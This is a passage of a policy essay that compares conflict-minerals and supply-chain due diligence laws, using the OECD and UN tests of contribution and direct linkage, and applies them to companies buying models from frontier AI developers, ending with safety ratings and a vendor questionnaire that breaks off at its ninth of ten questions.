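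Other evidence also suggests that conditions improved around tin, tantalum and tungsten mines. The US State Department reported in 2017 that tracing schemes had reduced the presence of armed groups at those mines. A 2020 study of mining communities found that households in areas with such schemes reported less interference from undisciplined soldiers, although they did not feel safer. Some of the improvement may have come from companies that took over small sites and brought in guards. The improvement was also fragile. In December 2023, UN experts reported that due diligence on the three metals had collapsed in one territory in North Kivu.

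### Violence that moved a few dozen kilometres

Chang and Christensen (2024), in *Can Audits Shift the Battleground?*, studied individual gold mines inspected under a regional certification scheme. The scheme lets a mine sell its gold legally, at a better price, if inspectors find no sign that it finances armed groups. Officials choose which mines to inspect, so owners of peaceful mines cannot volunteer.

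In the three years after the first inspection, the probability of conflict within 10 kilometres of a certified mine fell by 8.4 percentage points, or 31%, compared with uncertified mines in the same territory. It rose by 1.9 points at 25 to 50 kilometres and by 5.1 points at 50 to 75 kilometres. It hardly changed across the whole area within 75 kilometres.

Chang and Christensen think this happens because inspectors notice looting more easily than quiet taxation. An armed group that wants a share of the higher gold price therefore has a reason to keep the certified mine peaceful and tax it discreetly. Because its fighters are limited in number, it leaves other mines less protected. An inspector who visited only the certified mine would conclude that certification had worked.

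Officials may still have picked mines where they expected calm, but that would not easily explain why violence rose in a ring around those mines. Chang and Christensen also cast doubt on the earlier findings about gold. With newer data, they found no significant change in conflict around gold mines when Congress passed the law in 2010.

### Why the studies disagree

The table shows the main differences among the studies that compare territories in eastern Congo. For Baik and colleagues, it covers only their analysis of small mines.

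| Study | Records of violence | Assumed start of the effect | Around tin, tantalum and tungsten | Around gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parker and Vadheim | 2004–2012 | July 2010 | Battles shifted away | More battles |
| Stoop and colleagues | 2004–2015 | July 2010 | Weak evidence of less looting | More battles, looting and attacks on civilians |
| GAO | 2004–2022 | July 2010 | No consistent effect | Violence in more places |
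| Baik and colleagues | 2010–2019 | After 2014 | Less conflict than in other exposed territories | More conflict |

The same law can appear to succeed or fail depending on the starting date a study uses. Suppose a territory had ten violent events a year before 2010, twenty a year from 2011 to 2014, and fifteen a year after that. A study that compares the years before and after 2010 finds an increase. One that compares 2011–2014 with later years finds a 25% fall, because its "before" period includes the upheaval that followed the law. The GAO dismissed Baik and colleagues' main result partly for this reason. Baik and colleagues reported that a check with data from 2007 supported their assumption about earlier trends, which answers part of the criticism.

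A study's results also depend on which minerals it covers. Combining gold with the other three metals can hide opposite effects that cancel out, and eastern Congo has far more gold mines than mines for the other three.

The hardest problem is Congo's own mining ban, which President Joseph Kabila announced less than two months after the US law passed. In Stoop and colleagues' data, 22 of the 27 exposed territories are the ones under the ban, so comparing territories cannot separate the ban's immediate effects from the US law's.

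The GAO treats the ban as a response to the US law, and therefore as part of the law's effect, but this is debatable. The Congolese government said it wanted to deal with conflict minerals, but some scholars think it mainly wanted to control unlicensed miners, some of whom were working on land promised to industrial companies. The SEC cited observers who thought a mass rape in a mining area had prompted the ban. The ban could explain much of the violence in the short period Parker and Vadheim studied, but because it ended in March 2011, it is a less likely explanation for effects that lasted until 2015 or 2022.

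Together, the studies give good reason to believe that the law failed to bring peace to eastern Congo, and moderately good reason to believe that it pushed some violence towards gold-mining areas. They do not establish that it made the region more violent overall.

### How buyers' caution reached the miners

Many companies found it easier to leave eastern Congo than to investigate their suppliers there. In 2011, two electronics industry coalitions, whose members included Apple, Dell, HP, Microsoft, Motorola and Nokia, announced that they had stopped buying from smelters that could not show their minerals were unconnected to the conflict. The Malaysia Smelting Corporation, which had bought up to 80% of eastern Congo's tin, then stopped buying from the country.

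Congo supplied only a tiny fraction of the world's tin, tungsten and gold, and buyers had other sources even for tantalum, where its share was about 15%. For most of these metals, buyers could therefore ignore Congo's reserves, which the Enough Project had not expected. Official exports of tin, tantalum and tungsten fell sharply between 2010 and 2012. Smuggling could account for part of that fall, but satellite images showed that deforestation had slowed around those mines and not around gold mines, which suggests that mining had slowed too.

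Honest mines suffered along with the others because buyers that left the whole region had no need to distinguish between them. Good Authority's *In eastern Congo, economic colonialism in the guise of ethical consumption* found that armed groups controlled only a small number of mining sites, but described a large part of the local mining economy as forced into illegality or collapse. Chinese buyers outside the law's reach kept buying, but at a very large discount.

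As a result, miners lost work and earned less. Bloem found that the number of workers fell by 42% to 51% at the tin, tantalum and tungsten mines in one survey. Up to 16% of Congo's population depends on small-scale mining, so the losses hurt shopkeepers, farmers and families too. They may also have increased the violence, since a miner without an income has more reason to steal or join an armed group.

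A 2016 study by Parker, Jeremy Foltz and David Elsea found that more babies died in villages near the affected mines. *Unintended consequences in the Democratic Republic of the Congo*, an article from the researchers' university, published by UW–Madison CALS, describes the effects on violence and health as a ripple from the American law. Like the other early studies, the 2016 study covers a period when the boycott and Congo's mining ban overlapped, so not all the deaths can be attributed to buyers' decisions. But it shows that counting battles alone misses some of the harm.

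Armed groups had more options than miners. Some turned to charcoal, cannabis or palm oil, and others to gold. A smuggler can hide a valuable amount of gold in a pocket, and nobody can trace it once a refiner has melted it. Most Congolese gold goes to jewellery markets in the Middle East and Asia, where the SEC's rule does not apply. Congo's taxes also encourage smuggling. A campaign group estimated in 2021 that exporting small-scale gold legally cost 12% or 19% of its value, depending on the province. When researchers visited 829 mines between 2021 and 2023, they found interference by armed groups, soldiers or criminal networks at 55% of the gold mines and 35% of the others.

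### Germany and France

There is no body of research on the German and French laws like the one on Congo. Much of the evidence comes from surveys in which companies describe their own conduct, and they have reasons to present themselves well. Surveys can show that a company has hired staff, analysed its risks or sent out a new code of conduct, but not that a factory in Bangladesh has unlocked its fire exits.

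A better study would be hard to design because the European laws cover suppliers all over the world and harms from unpaid wages to pollution. Section 1502 concerns four metals from one region and aims mainly at one kind of harm, so researchers could compare places with and without the relevant mines. For the European laws, a researcher could compare suppliers of German companies just above the size threshold with suppliers of companies just below it, but would need to know who those suppliers are and how they treat their workers. Many factories also sell to both kinds of company, so the two groups would overlap.

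Germany's law is recent, and BAFA no longer examines companies' reports. If parliament abolishes the reports, researchers will lose one of the few sources they could compare from year to year. If they have not measured any benefits in Germany, that would therefore be weak evidence about whether the duty can work when an authority enforces it.

### A law that presumes guilt

The Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, which US customs has enforced since June 2022, is much stronger. It presumes that goods made wholly or partly in Xinjiang, in western China, are the product of forced labour, and bars them from the United States. The same presumption applies to goods from companies on a government list, wherever the final product was made. An importer can overcome the presumption only with clear and convincing evidence that no forced labour was involved.

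A company can comply with Section 1502 while reporting that it could not find out where its minerals came from, but a clothing importer that cannot say where its cotton grew risks losing the shipment. Customs officers can detain a container of shirts even if the importer bought them from a factory in Vietnam and did not know that the cotton came from Xinjiang. The importer then has to trace the cotton or show that the presumption does not apply.

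The Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act gives suppliers a strong reason to keep records, because a supplier that cannot document its materials becomes a risk to its customers. It also makes leaving Xinjiang the obvious choice for buyers. Outside inspectors cannot work freely there, so a factory that treats its workers well has almost no way to prove it. Congress accepted this drawback because it regarded the forced labour as a state programme that an individual buyer could not improve by staying.

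Detentions are easy to count, but they show only that the authorities are enforcing the law, not that workers in Xinjiang are free. The importer may be able to send the detained goods to another country, and a manufacturer can reserve cotton from elsewhere for its American customers and use Xinjiang cotton for everyone else. Falling imports from Xinjiang could therefore mean that there is less forced labour, that the goods are going to customers elsewhere, or that the same cotton is arriving in clothes from a third country. To tell these apart, researchers would have to follow trade through several countries and know what was happening inside the factories.

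### What the findings can tell other lawmakers

The Congo studies examine a disclosure law that put few limits on companies disengaging from suppliers. The German Act and the EU directive make disengagement a last resort, which is a sensible response to what happened in Congo, but none of these studies tests whether it works.

Continued violence does not prove that companies' efforts were worthless, because ethnic tensions, land disputes, corruption and interference by neighbouring states also contribute to the fighting. Experts told the GAO they would not expect the SEC's rule to reduce it much by itself. A duty on buyers might achieve more if it targeted conditions that suppliers control directly, such as locked fire exits.

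The explanation of how the harm moved is the part of the Congo case that applies best elsewhere. Buyers could leave at little cost, other buyers were ready to replace them, and armed groups had a substitute that was harder to trace. Lawmakers can look for the same conditions in any market, including AI, where customers might turn to developers that face less scrutiny.

Stoop and colleagues could not evaluate a duty on catastrophic AI risk in the same way. They had 6,542 recorded conflict events to study, while an evaluator of an AI law would hope to have no catastrophes to count. The evaluator would instead have to measure whether developers had changed their conduct by testing more thoroughly, securing their models better, or delaying a release when the test results were bad.

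## When a customer shares responsibility for a supplier's harm

A law that tries to change AI developers' conduct through their customers must specify how much responsibility each customer bears. The UN and OECD standards base this on whether a company caused the harm, contributed to it or is directly linked to it. Ruggie (2016) stressed that each kind of involvement carries a different responsibility. The table is based on the OECD's 2018 general guidance.

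| Involvement | When it applies | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | The company's own activities are enough to produce the harm. | Stop or prevent the harm, and remedy any that has occurred. |
| Contribute | The company's activities produce the harm in combination with those of others, or they cause, facilitate or incentivise someone else to do it. | Stop or prevent its own contribution, use its leverage to reduce the remaining harm as far as possible, and remedy its share. |
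| Directly linked | The company has not contributed, but a business partner's harm is connected with its operations, products or services. | Use its leverage to get the partner to prevent or reduce the harm. It does not have to provide the remedy itself. |

A company's activities include its failures to act. These categories do not determine legal liability, which courts decide under national law.

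A company can be "directly linked" to harm without a direct contract with whoever caused it. If children mine cobalt that ends up in a company's products, the company can be directly linked to child labour through the smelter and the trader. An insurer that buys a model through a cloud provider can also be linked to the developer's harm. Ruggie (2017) explained that he put "directly" before "linked" because the harm must be connected with the company's operations, products or services. A chief executive's friendship with a government minister does not link the company to every abuse the government commits.

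### The OECD's AI scenarios

The OECD's AI guidance uses invented companies to illustrate each degree of involvement. In one example, Company V causes harm to its users' privacy by training a generative model partly on their private data without properly informing them, and by failing to stop the model from leaking the data.

Company X sells software that monitors workers through cameras, emails and internal messages, and flags behaviour such as frequent criticism of the employer. Company A, which has reportedly been fined for illegal union busting, buys the software and uses the results to help decide whom to dismiss for organising a union. Company X contributes to the harm because it designed a product whose intended use was likely to hurt people, without sufficient safeguards, and sold it to a customer with a bad record. Company X would not contribute if an academic institution obtained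 the same software for a productivity study and then monitored its own staff without their consent, because neither the stated purpose nor the customer would have given Company X reason to expect harm.

Company Y is developing a system to detect skin cancer and buys a set of labelled images from Company B. Many of Company B's workers say that reviewing graphic images has damaged their mental health, and Company B offers them no support. Company Y is directly linked to this harm.

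None of these scenarios concerns an ordinary customer of a careless frontier developer. Company A buys AI but causes the harm itself. Company Y is a closer match because its supplier harms other people, although those people made the data that Company Y bought.

The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights' *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025) deals with buyers more directly, confirming that companies are responsible for respecting human rights when they use AI systems that others developed. But it focuses on "narrow" AI built for specific tasks and does not directly cover how developers build their systems, so it offers little guidance on the risks of frontier development.

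### When a contribution is substantial

Under the OECD's standards a contribution must be substantial, which excludes "minor or trivial contributions". The OECD sets no percentage. It suggests considering three factors:

- how far the company encouraged the harm or made it more likely
- whether the company knew, or should have known, that the harm could happen
- whether the company did anything that actually reduced the risk

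In one of its examples, a retailer sets a delivery time it knows to be impossible and restricts the factory's use of subcontractors. The retailer may be contributing to excessive overtime, even if it buys only a small part of the factory's output. In another example, an investor's vote matters more than the size of its investment. The investor sits on the board of a steel plant and votes against equipment to treat polluted water, and the run-off then contaminates a community's drinking water.

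The UN's Guiding Principles do not explicitly require a contribution to be substantial. But the UN human rights office, OHCHR, said in 2017 advice to BankTrack, a group that campaigns on bank lending, that they lead to nearly the same result in practice. OHCHR reasoned that a contribution has to make the harm happen or make it more likely, so an action with only a trivial effect on the other company's decisions does not count. The advice concerns banks and their clients, but OHCHR noted that much of it would also apply to suppliers.

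The severity of a harm does not make a company's contribution to it substantial. Ruggie objected when a draft of the OECD's guidance used the word "significant" in its test for contribution. He pointed out that, under the standards, severity affects what a company should do and which harms it should address first, but not whether it is involved. An AI buyer's trivial payment therefore does not become a substantial contribution just because the possible harm is catastrophic.

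### When a link becomes a contribution

A company's involvement in a harm can change over time. According to the OECD, if Company Y keeps buying images from Company B and does nothing to reduce the harm, it may go from being directly linked to the harm to contributing to it. OHCHR applies the same reasoning to a bank that learns of abuse by a client. The bank could raise the problem with the client's board, persuade other banks to do the same, or make further lending conditional on a solution. If it fails to take such reasonable steps, it could eventually be facilitating the abuse.

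This rule is hard to reconcile with the requirement that a contribution be substantial. A buyer's silence makes harm more likely only if speaking up could have made it less likely. Company B might depend on Company Y for much of its income and take continued orders as a sign that its customers accept the working conditions. But a frontier developer learns almost nothing from the silence of one small customer among thousands. The most sensible reading is that inaction counts as contribution mainly for buyers that have some influence or know something others do not.

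Even a small buyer can't ignore a supplier's harm. OHCHR states that a company can be directly linked to the harm without having leverage over the supplier. Such a company should look for ways to gain influence, such as acting with others.

When a buyer has real influence over a supplier, its responsibility depends heavily on what it does after a warning. Suppose a large bank learns that its AI developer released a model without running the tests it had promised. If the bank renews its contract without asking about the tests, it moves towards contributing to any harm that results. If it demands the results and makes renewal depend on them, it remains only linked to the harm, even if the model later helps someone do something serious. OHCHR ties contribution to what a company did or failed to do, because judging by the outcome would blame careful and careless companies alike.

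### What $10 million a year pays for

Suppose an insurer spends $10 million a year with a frontier developer whose revenue is $17 billion a quarter, or $68 billion annualised. The insurer would supply about 0.015% of that revenue, an amount the developer would earn in about 80 minutes.

Together, customers' payments support and encourage the development of more capable models, both by providing money and by showing investors that there is demand. If some of that development is dangerous, customers are collectively helping to make it possible.

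The OECD's test, however, applies to what one company does. Gaining or losing the insurer's $10 million would hardly affect the pace of a training run. The insurer could foresee in general terms that frontier AI might be dangerous, since developers publish such warnings, but it may not know of any particular failing. It may also have done nothing to reduce the risk, which counts against it but does not make up for the lack of any noticeable effect. The OECD adds that a business relationship, or an activity that only creates the general conditions for harm, does not necessarily amount to a contribution. OHCHR similarly looks for a specific action or decision that gave the other company a reason to act harmfully.

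An ordinary purchase of this size is therefore not a contribution under either standard. Yet 6,800 such customers would supply all of the developer's revenue, even though each one's part would be trivial. The standards cover harm that several companies produce together, but they have no category for a large harm made up entirely of trivial contributions.

The insurer may still be directly linked to the harm. The link is clear for harm to the people who labelled the model's training data, because their work is part of the service the insurer uses. It is weaker if a criminal uses the same model to design a pathogen, since that use has nothing to do with summarising claims. It is weaker still for harm from a more capable model that the developer has never sold.

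The standards leave room for disagreement about these cases. The OECD explains Company Y's link simply by its business relationship with Company B, which suggests a broad reading. Ruggie's letter supports a stricter one, in which a relationship alone is not enough. OHCHR also requires a connection between the harm and the bank's own financial product. Such a connection is easier to establish for a bank, whose product is money, than for an insurer. On the strict reading, the insurer may have no responsibility under these standards for the most dangerous things its developer does.

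### Larger buyers and co-designers

A buyer a thousand times larger would spend $10 billion a year, or about 15% of the same developer's annualised revenue. Few companies could spend that much for their own use, so such a buyer would probably be a cloud provider or another reseller. The developer would have to take the buyer's wishes seriously, much as an audit firm would with a client that paid 15% of its fees.

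This buyer's decisions matter more because of its size, but size alone does not make it a contributor. A promise to spend $10 billion a year for five years could help a developer finance a data centre that it could not otherwise afford. If the contract also imposes a heavy penalty for delivering the next model late, the buyer is in much the same position as the retailer with the impossible delivery time, because it could have foreseen that the penalty would give the developer a reason to cut safety testing short.

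Some banks have argued that they would generally not contribute to harm from their clients' operations. Ruggie rejected this because it would make contribution almost impossible by definition, which he thought defied "common logic". The same objection would apply to a rule that paying an AI developer never contributes to harm.

A buyer that helps design a product can contribute to harm even if it provides very little of the supplier's revenue. Suppose a drug company pays $10 million for a version of a model adapted to its laboratory work. It asks the developer to remove filters that block dangerous biological questions, then gives hundreds of outside contractors access without checking who they are. The company provides only 0.015% of the developer's revenue, but it requested the change that creates the danger, and its scientists are well placed to foresee misuse. If it had limited access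 to a few identified researchers and asked for extra testing, it would have reduced the risk and been less likely to count as contributing to any harm.

### Four moral grounds for a buyer's duty

The UN and OECD categories are rules that governments and companies could agree on, but they do not settle what a buyer morally owes. Philosophers and legal scholars have proposed several grounds for a duty, some of which depend less on the size of the purchase.

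People should not help others do harm, and paying for a harmful activity can help it continue. The main objection is that one small buyer makes no difference. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a thousand torturers who each increase the pain of a thousand victims by an amount too small to notice. Together they inflict agony, and Parfit concluded that each of them acts wrongly.

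A tiny share of an enormous harm can also be large in absolute terms. Suppose, for illustration, that one year of a developer's revenue added one percentage point to the chance of an event that would kill 100 million people. That would be one million expected deaths, and the insurer's proportional share would be about 147. The OECD's test depends instead on how much the insurer increased the risk, about 1.5 in a million in this example.

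The calculation holds only if each dollar adds equally to the danger, and it may not. If the insurer left, the developer might sell the same computing capacity to another customer, so the insurer's purchase would have little effect. The insurer's money might also go to a less careful rival, in which case leaving would increase the risk. Nobody knows whether one AI purchase raises or lowers the risk, whereas each of Parfit's torturers adds to the harm.

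A buyer may owe something because it benefits from another company's wrongdoing, even if it did nothing to cause it. In *On Benefiting from Injustice* (2007), Daniel Butt argued that people who benefit from an injustice can owe its victims compensation. The United Nations' Guiding Principles acknowledge that the public may see a company as complicit if it appears to benefit from a partner's abuse.

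The objection is that an innocent beneficiary has done nothing wrong, and that a lucky gain is a poor reason to single out one person to pay. A duty based on benefit still applies when a buyer's share is small, but it shrinks with the benefit. If a developer saved $50 million by skipping safety tests and passed all of it on to customers in proportion to their spending, the insurer would gain about $7,400. Handing over that sum would not make the developer run the tests, and there may be no victims yet to receive it.

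Ruggie had a different reason for opposing the use of benefit to define a direct link. Companies can be involved in abuse through relationships that bring them no commercial benefit, for example when a state agency demands private data from an internet company. A test based on benefit would leave those cases out.

**Leverage.** Wood (2012), in *The Case for Leverage-Based Corporate Human Rights Responsibility*, argued that a company can have a duty to use its influence even if it contributed nothing to the problem. The duty arises when four conditions are met:

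- The company has a morally significant connection with the wrongdoer or the victims.
- It can help to improve the situation.
- It can do so at an acceptable cost.
- The threat to human rights is serious enough.

Ruggie rejected leverage as a basis for responsibility because it assumes that "can implies ought". A company might have some influence over a great many organisations, and it would be unreasonable to hold it responsible for all of them. He also feared political interference and strategic manipulation if companies had to act wherever they could. Wood's conditions answer much of this by limiting the duty to cases where the threat is serious and the company can afford to act. Wood also pointed out that Ruggie's final Guiding Principles accept leverage as a basis for responsibility in a limited form. A company that is directly linked to a harm has not contributed to it, so its duty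 to act must rest partly on its ability to influence the company that did.

The insurer's contract connects it to the developer, and asking about safety tests takes little effort. It is less certain that asking would help. One customer's letter may have no effect, but a standard question from hundreds of customers might have some. The insurer therefore has a modest duty to ask and to join others in asking, but not a duty to abandon a product it depends on.

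In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), the political philosopher Iris Marion Young argued that everyone who takes part in an unjust system shares a responsibility to change it. She developed this account largely to explain what shoppers owe to workers in clothing sweatshops. A shopper who buys a shirt does not cause the low wages or locked doors, and may break no moral rule, but takes part in a system in which millions of ordinary decisions keep those conditions in place. The shared responsibility concerns future conditions and does not imply guilt, and people can meet it only by acting together. How much each person should do depends on their power, privilege, interest in change and ability to organise with others.

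Young's account does not require any single purchase to make a difference, so it fits the insurer's position well. Its weaknesses are that it sets no clear point at which someone has done enough and assigns no blame to those who do nothing. Martha Nussbaum argued in her foreword to the book that people who keep neglecting this kind of responsibility do become guilty.

Frontier AI also may not be an unjust structure in Young's sense. In the clothing trade, some people are exposed to domination or deprivation while others gain, but an AI catastrophe could kill developers, customers and strangers alike. The better argument for calling frontier AI unjust is that a few companies decide, without asking, how much risk everyone else must bear, and keep most of the profit.

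Leverage and participation are therefore the most useful grounds for a buyer with a 0.015% share, and both support joint action and small, affordable steps. Contribution is the stronger ground for a buyer that spends billions or helps design the product, and it can justify much heavier duties, including a share of the remedy.

### Whether there is a wrong to share in

An AI buyer could object that all these arguments assume the developer is doing something wrong. Developing AI is lawful and may bring great benefits, for example in medicine. If the developer is doing nothing wrong, its customers have no wrongdoing to share responsibility for.

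Under the United Nations' Guiding Principles, a customer may share responsibility for harm from AI development even if that development is lawful, because the responsibility to respect human rights exists "over and above compliance with national laws". Lawfulness matters much more for criminal complicity. International criminal law generally requires a company to have knowingly given help that had a substantial effect on a crime, so buying a lawful service from a lawful company will rarely count as complicity.

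The objection is stronger against an analogy with conflict minerals. When a militia extorts money from miners, the extortion is wrong however carefully the militia does it. A buyer whose money reaches the militia is funding that wrong, so the natural remedy is to stop the payments.

Building a dam, by contrast, is permissible and often useful, but a careless builder can drive people from their homes. OHCHR uses a similar example, in which a bank finances an infrastructure project with a clear risk of forced displacement. The bank may contribute to the harm if it knew or should have known of the risk and did nothing to make its client prevent the displacement. Its fault is ignoring the risk, not lending, which OHCHR regards as an important service to commerce.

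If frontier AI can be developed with enough care, as is commonly believed, then developing it is more like the dam than the militia, and a buyer has no reason to feel guilty merely for paying a developer. But the buyer may share responsibility for harm if its demands reward carelessness, or if it has influence over the developer and ignores good evidence of carelessness.

Some people reject that view of frontier AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that nobody knows how to build superhuman AI safely and that governments should stop companies from trying. If they are right, paying a company to pursue it is closer to funding the militia, and asking for better tests would not fix the problem. A due diligence duty to stay with a vendor and press for improvement assumes that they are wrong, or at least that careful development is possible.

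The benefits of AI help explain why developing it might be permissible, but they do not excuse carelessness. Under the Guiding Principles, a company's good works do not offset its failure to respect human rights elsewhere. For example, a company that builds a dam to power a city is still responsible if it floods a village without warning.

What counts as enough care is partly settled. The OECD's practical examples for developers include testing models by attacking them, protecting their weights, watching for insider threats, and considering misuse within the company before release. A developer that is not confident it can train a safe model at the planned scale could train a smaller or weaker one first. If significant harm is imminent, it should responsibly halt development and deployment until it can manage the risk. The guidance's list of uses that other frameworks consider high-risk includes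 those that could make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons easier to obtain.

A buyer can compare a developer's conduct with these examples, but auditors still lack accepted criteria. It is reasonable to blame a buyer for ignoring stolen weights, a broken promise or a known flaw, but much harder to blame one for failing to demand a level of safety that experts have not yet agreed on.

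## What a comparable duty would ask of a company choosing an AI vendor

A buyer can look into a developer's conduct without knowing how much safety testing is enough. It can find out what the developer has promised, whether the developer kept its promises, and whether anyone independent has checked.

The OECD already asks ordinary AI users for a modest version of this. They should list every use of AI in the company, from recruitment to customer service, decide which uses need a closer look, and identify the companies that develop and deploy the systems. If a developer looks high-risk, the buyer should ask it directly about:

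- its commitments to national or international standards on responsible AI
- the significant risks it has found, and how it decided which to address first
- what it has done or plans to do about them, with dates where possible
- how it tracks the results
- any remedy it has provided

If the developer does not answer, or answers too vaguely, the buyer can rely on safety ratings, academic studies and reports by campaign groups instead, while it keeps pressing for a clear answer.

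An insurer that uses a model only to summarise claims might never question the developer, because its own use of AI is fairly harmless and the OECD lets such users focus their effort elsewhere. A duty aimed at catastrophic risk should instead apply when the developer trains frontier models, regardless of how the buyer uses the model it bought.

### The duty in six steps

The law could require a covered buyer to know which frontier developers it depends on. Before signing a contract, and at least once a year afterwards, the buyer would have to find out how each developer manages catastrophic risk across the whole company. If it found failings, it would have to use whatever influence it had to get them corrected. It would also have to publish what it did.

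| OECD step | What the buyer does | Evidence it needs | Does the evidence exist in late 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Policy | The board puts an executive in charge and decides which failings would rule a developer out. | Its own decisions | Yes |
| 2. Identify and assess | Staff trace each model to its developer and examine the developer's conduct. | Contracts, safety frameworks, test results, audits | Promises and some test results are public. Audits are rare. |
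| 3. Prevent and mitigate | The buyer gives weight to conduct when it chooses, writes conditions into the contract, and limits what the model can do in its own systems. | The vendor's agreement, the buyer's own tests | Partly. Small customers can seldom negotiate terms. |
| 4. Track | Staff compare each new framework with the old one and check whether promised improvements happened. | Dated copies, incident reports, repeat audits | Copies are easy to keep. Most incident reports go only to governments. |
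| 5. Communicate | The buyer names its developers and lists what it asked for and received. | Its own records | Yes |
| 6. Remedy | The buyer pays a share if it contributed to harm, and otherwise presses the developer to pay. | Proof of who contributed what | Rarely |

The words "across the whole company" matter most because they cover models the developer has not sold, which the EU directive largely leaves out. The review is yearly, rather than every five years as under the directive, because a developer may release several models in a year.

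Like the German and EU duties, this would be a duty of effort. The OECD describes due diligence as a standard of improvement, not of perfection. If a system poses some risks that are very severe but unlikely and others that are milder but likely, the OECD also expects its developer to show that it is monitoring both. A buyer could apply the same rule to its own assessment, so that it could not leave out catastrophic risk just because data labellers' wages were easier to check.

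### What developers publish, and what the law adds

Most of the public evidence is in developers' safety frameworks and system cards. A system card, or model card, describes what a particular model can do, where it fails and how it did in safety tests. A buyer should read the two documents together, since the card helps show whether the developer did what it promised in the framework. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, noted that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card although it had committed to share evaluation results, an omission that a purchasing manager with no technical training could have spotted.

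Some published frameworks are not mainly about catastrophe. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares these frameworks, notes that Nvidia and Cohere emphasise risks in particular fields of use. Cohere also explicitly excludes the danger of models acting autonomously or copying themselves, because it considers the research immature.

Three laws make some of this evidence compulsory:

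- **The EU's AI Act** places duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". A developer can show that it complies by signing a code of practice, under which it must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. The buyer learns mainly that a regulator has received the document. A customer that builds the model into an AI system of its own gets more, because the Act entitles it to technical documentation.
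- **California's SB 53**, in force since January 2026, makes large frontier developers publish their frameworks and cover internal use of their models. A developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues consider it legally unclear what counts as one. Developers must also report serious incidents to the state, but the public cannot read those reports.
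- **New York's RAISE Act**, signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It also requires published frameworks, and it gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state.

These laws make promises public but do much less to give buyers proof that they are kept. The audits Illinois will require do not begin until 2028. The federal government's accord with six companies may produce something sooner. Stan reported that, besides the deadline for hiring auditors, the companies have set dates in January 2027 for control standards and board reviews. But the accord is nonbinding, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The White House task force behind it has also ordered work on a way to report incidents, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

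Three bills in Congress would help buyers much more. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, explain that all three would have a new regulator set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release, including release to the developer's own staff. The MONITOR and FRONTIER bills would leave the testing to independent organisations. If any of the bills passed, a buyer could rely on the judgement of people with real access to the models. None is law yet, and most of the SAFE AI Act would take 18 months to come into effect.

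### What the safety ratings measure

A buyer whose developer does not answer can turn to two sets of ratings that concern conduct.

Seven outside experts graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), using evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks, collected public documents on 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment, governance and information sharing. It also sent each company 35 questions, and five companies replied. The experts graded each area and could choose how to weight the indicators. The institute then averaged the grades.

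Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI rated only the safety frameworks of 12 companies. They scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A commitment worded "we will" earned more than one worded "we may consider". The median company scored 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its rivals on every criterion would have scored 51%.

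The table covers the nine companies in the index. "Existential safety" is the institute's name for preparation against extreme risks from future systems.

| Developer | Overall grade, July 2026 | Existential safety grade | SaferAI framework score, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | D+ | 34% |
| OpenAI | C | D+ | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | C | D | 20% |
| Meta | D+ | F | 21% |
| Z.ai | D- | F | No framework |
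| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | No framework |
| xAI | F | F | 16% |
| DeepSeek | F | F | No framework |
| Mistral | F | F | No framework |

For a buyer concerned with catastrophe, the grades for separate areas are more useful than the overall grade, which also reflects matters such as privacy, watermarks and military contracts. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warned readers against treating the scores as certificates that a model is safe in use.

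Both ratings depend heavily on what companies choose to disclose. The Future of Life Institute acknowledged that it could not verify companies' claims and often could not distinguish poor transparency from poor practice. It did not assess how well developers protect their model weights, because developers rarely publish this information. Stelling and colleagues checked whether a framework contained a commitment but did not judge the commitment's quality, so a careful developer can score below a careless one that has more thorough documents.

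The raters' independence is also open to question. The institute chose its own panel, which includes founders of advocacy groups. SaferAI helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework, which then came third of the 12 frameworks with 24%. Stelling and colleagues disclosed this and published their reasons for every score, so a sceptical buyer can check them.

The ratings also go out of date quickly. The 2025 scores are based on a version of Anthropic's framework that the company replaced in February 2026, and SaferAI has since updated its public ratings. By July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models came close to danger limits. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described the voluntary system as eroding before governments had established a durable alternative.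 Since developers do not always explain such changes, a buyer should save a dated copy of the framework when it signs the contract.

Other ratings concern the product. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, launched an index in December 2026 to help customers choose. Its *Toward a safer future* (2026) explains that the index measures how reliably models refuse harmful requests, even when users try common tricks, while still answering harmless ones. A high score is some evidence that the developer worked carefully, but it doesn't show who can stop a release or what the developer is training now.

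### Ten questions for the vendor

The questionnaire below is short enough for a purchasing department to use. If the vendor is a reseller, it would have to get the answers from the developer.

| Question | Who can answer it |
|---|---|
| 1. Which developer trained the model, and will you tell us before you switch to another? | The vendor |
| 2. Does the developer's safety framework cover models it uses only internally? | Public documents |
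| 3. Which dangerous abilities did it test for before releasing this model, and what did it find? | Public documents, mainly the system card |
| 4. Which safety commitments has it weakened or broken in the past two years, and why? | Public documents for most known cases; the vendor for the reasons |
| 5. Which outside auditors have examined the company, in what depth, who paid them and what did they find? | The vendor, unless the audit is public |
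| 6. Who can stop a release, and when did that person last do so? | The vendor, though some frameworks answer the first half |
| 7. Who last tested whether an intruder could steal the model's weights, and how far did they get? | The vendor, in confidence |
| 8. Which serious safety incidents has it reported to an authority in the past year? | The vendor |
| 9. How likely are its models to contribute to a catastrophe? | Nobody outside, and perhaps nobody inside |
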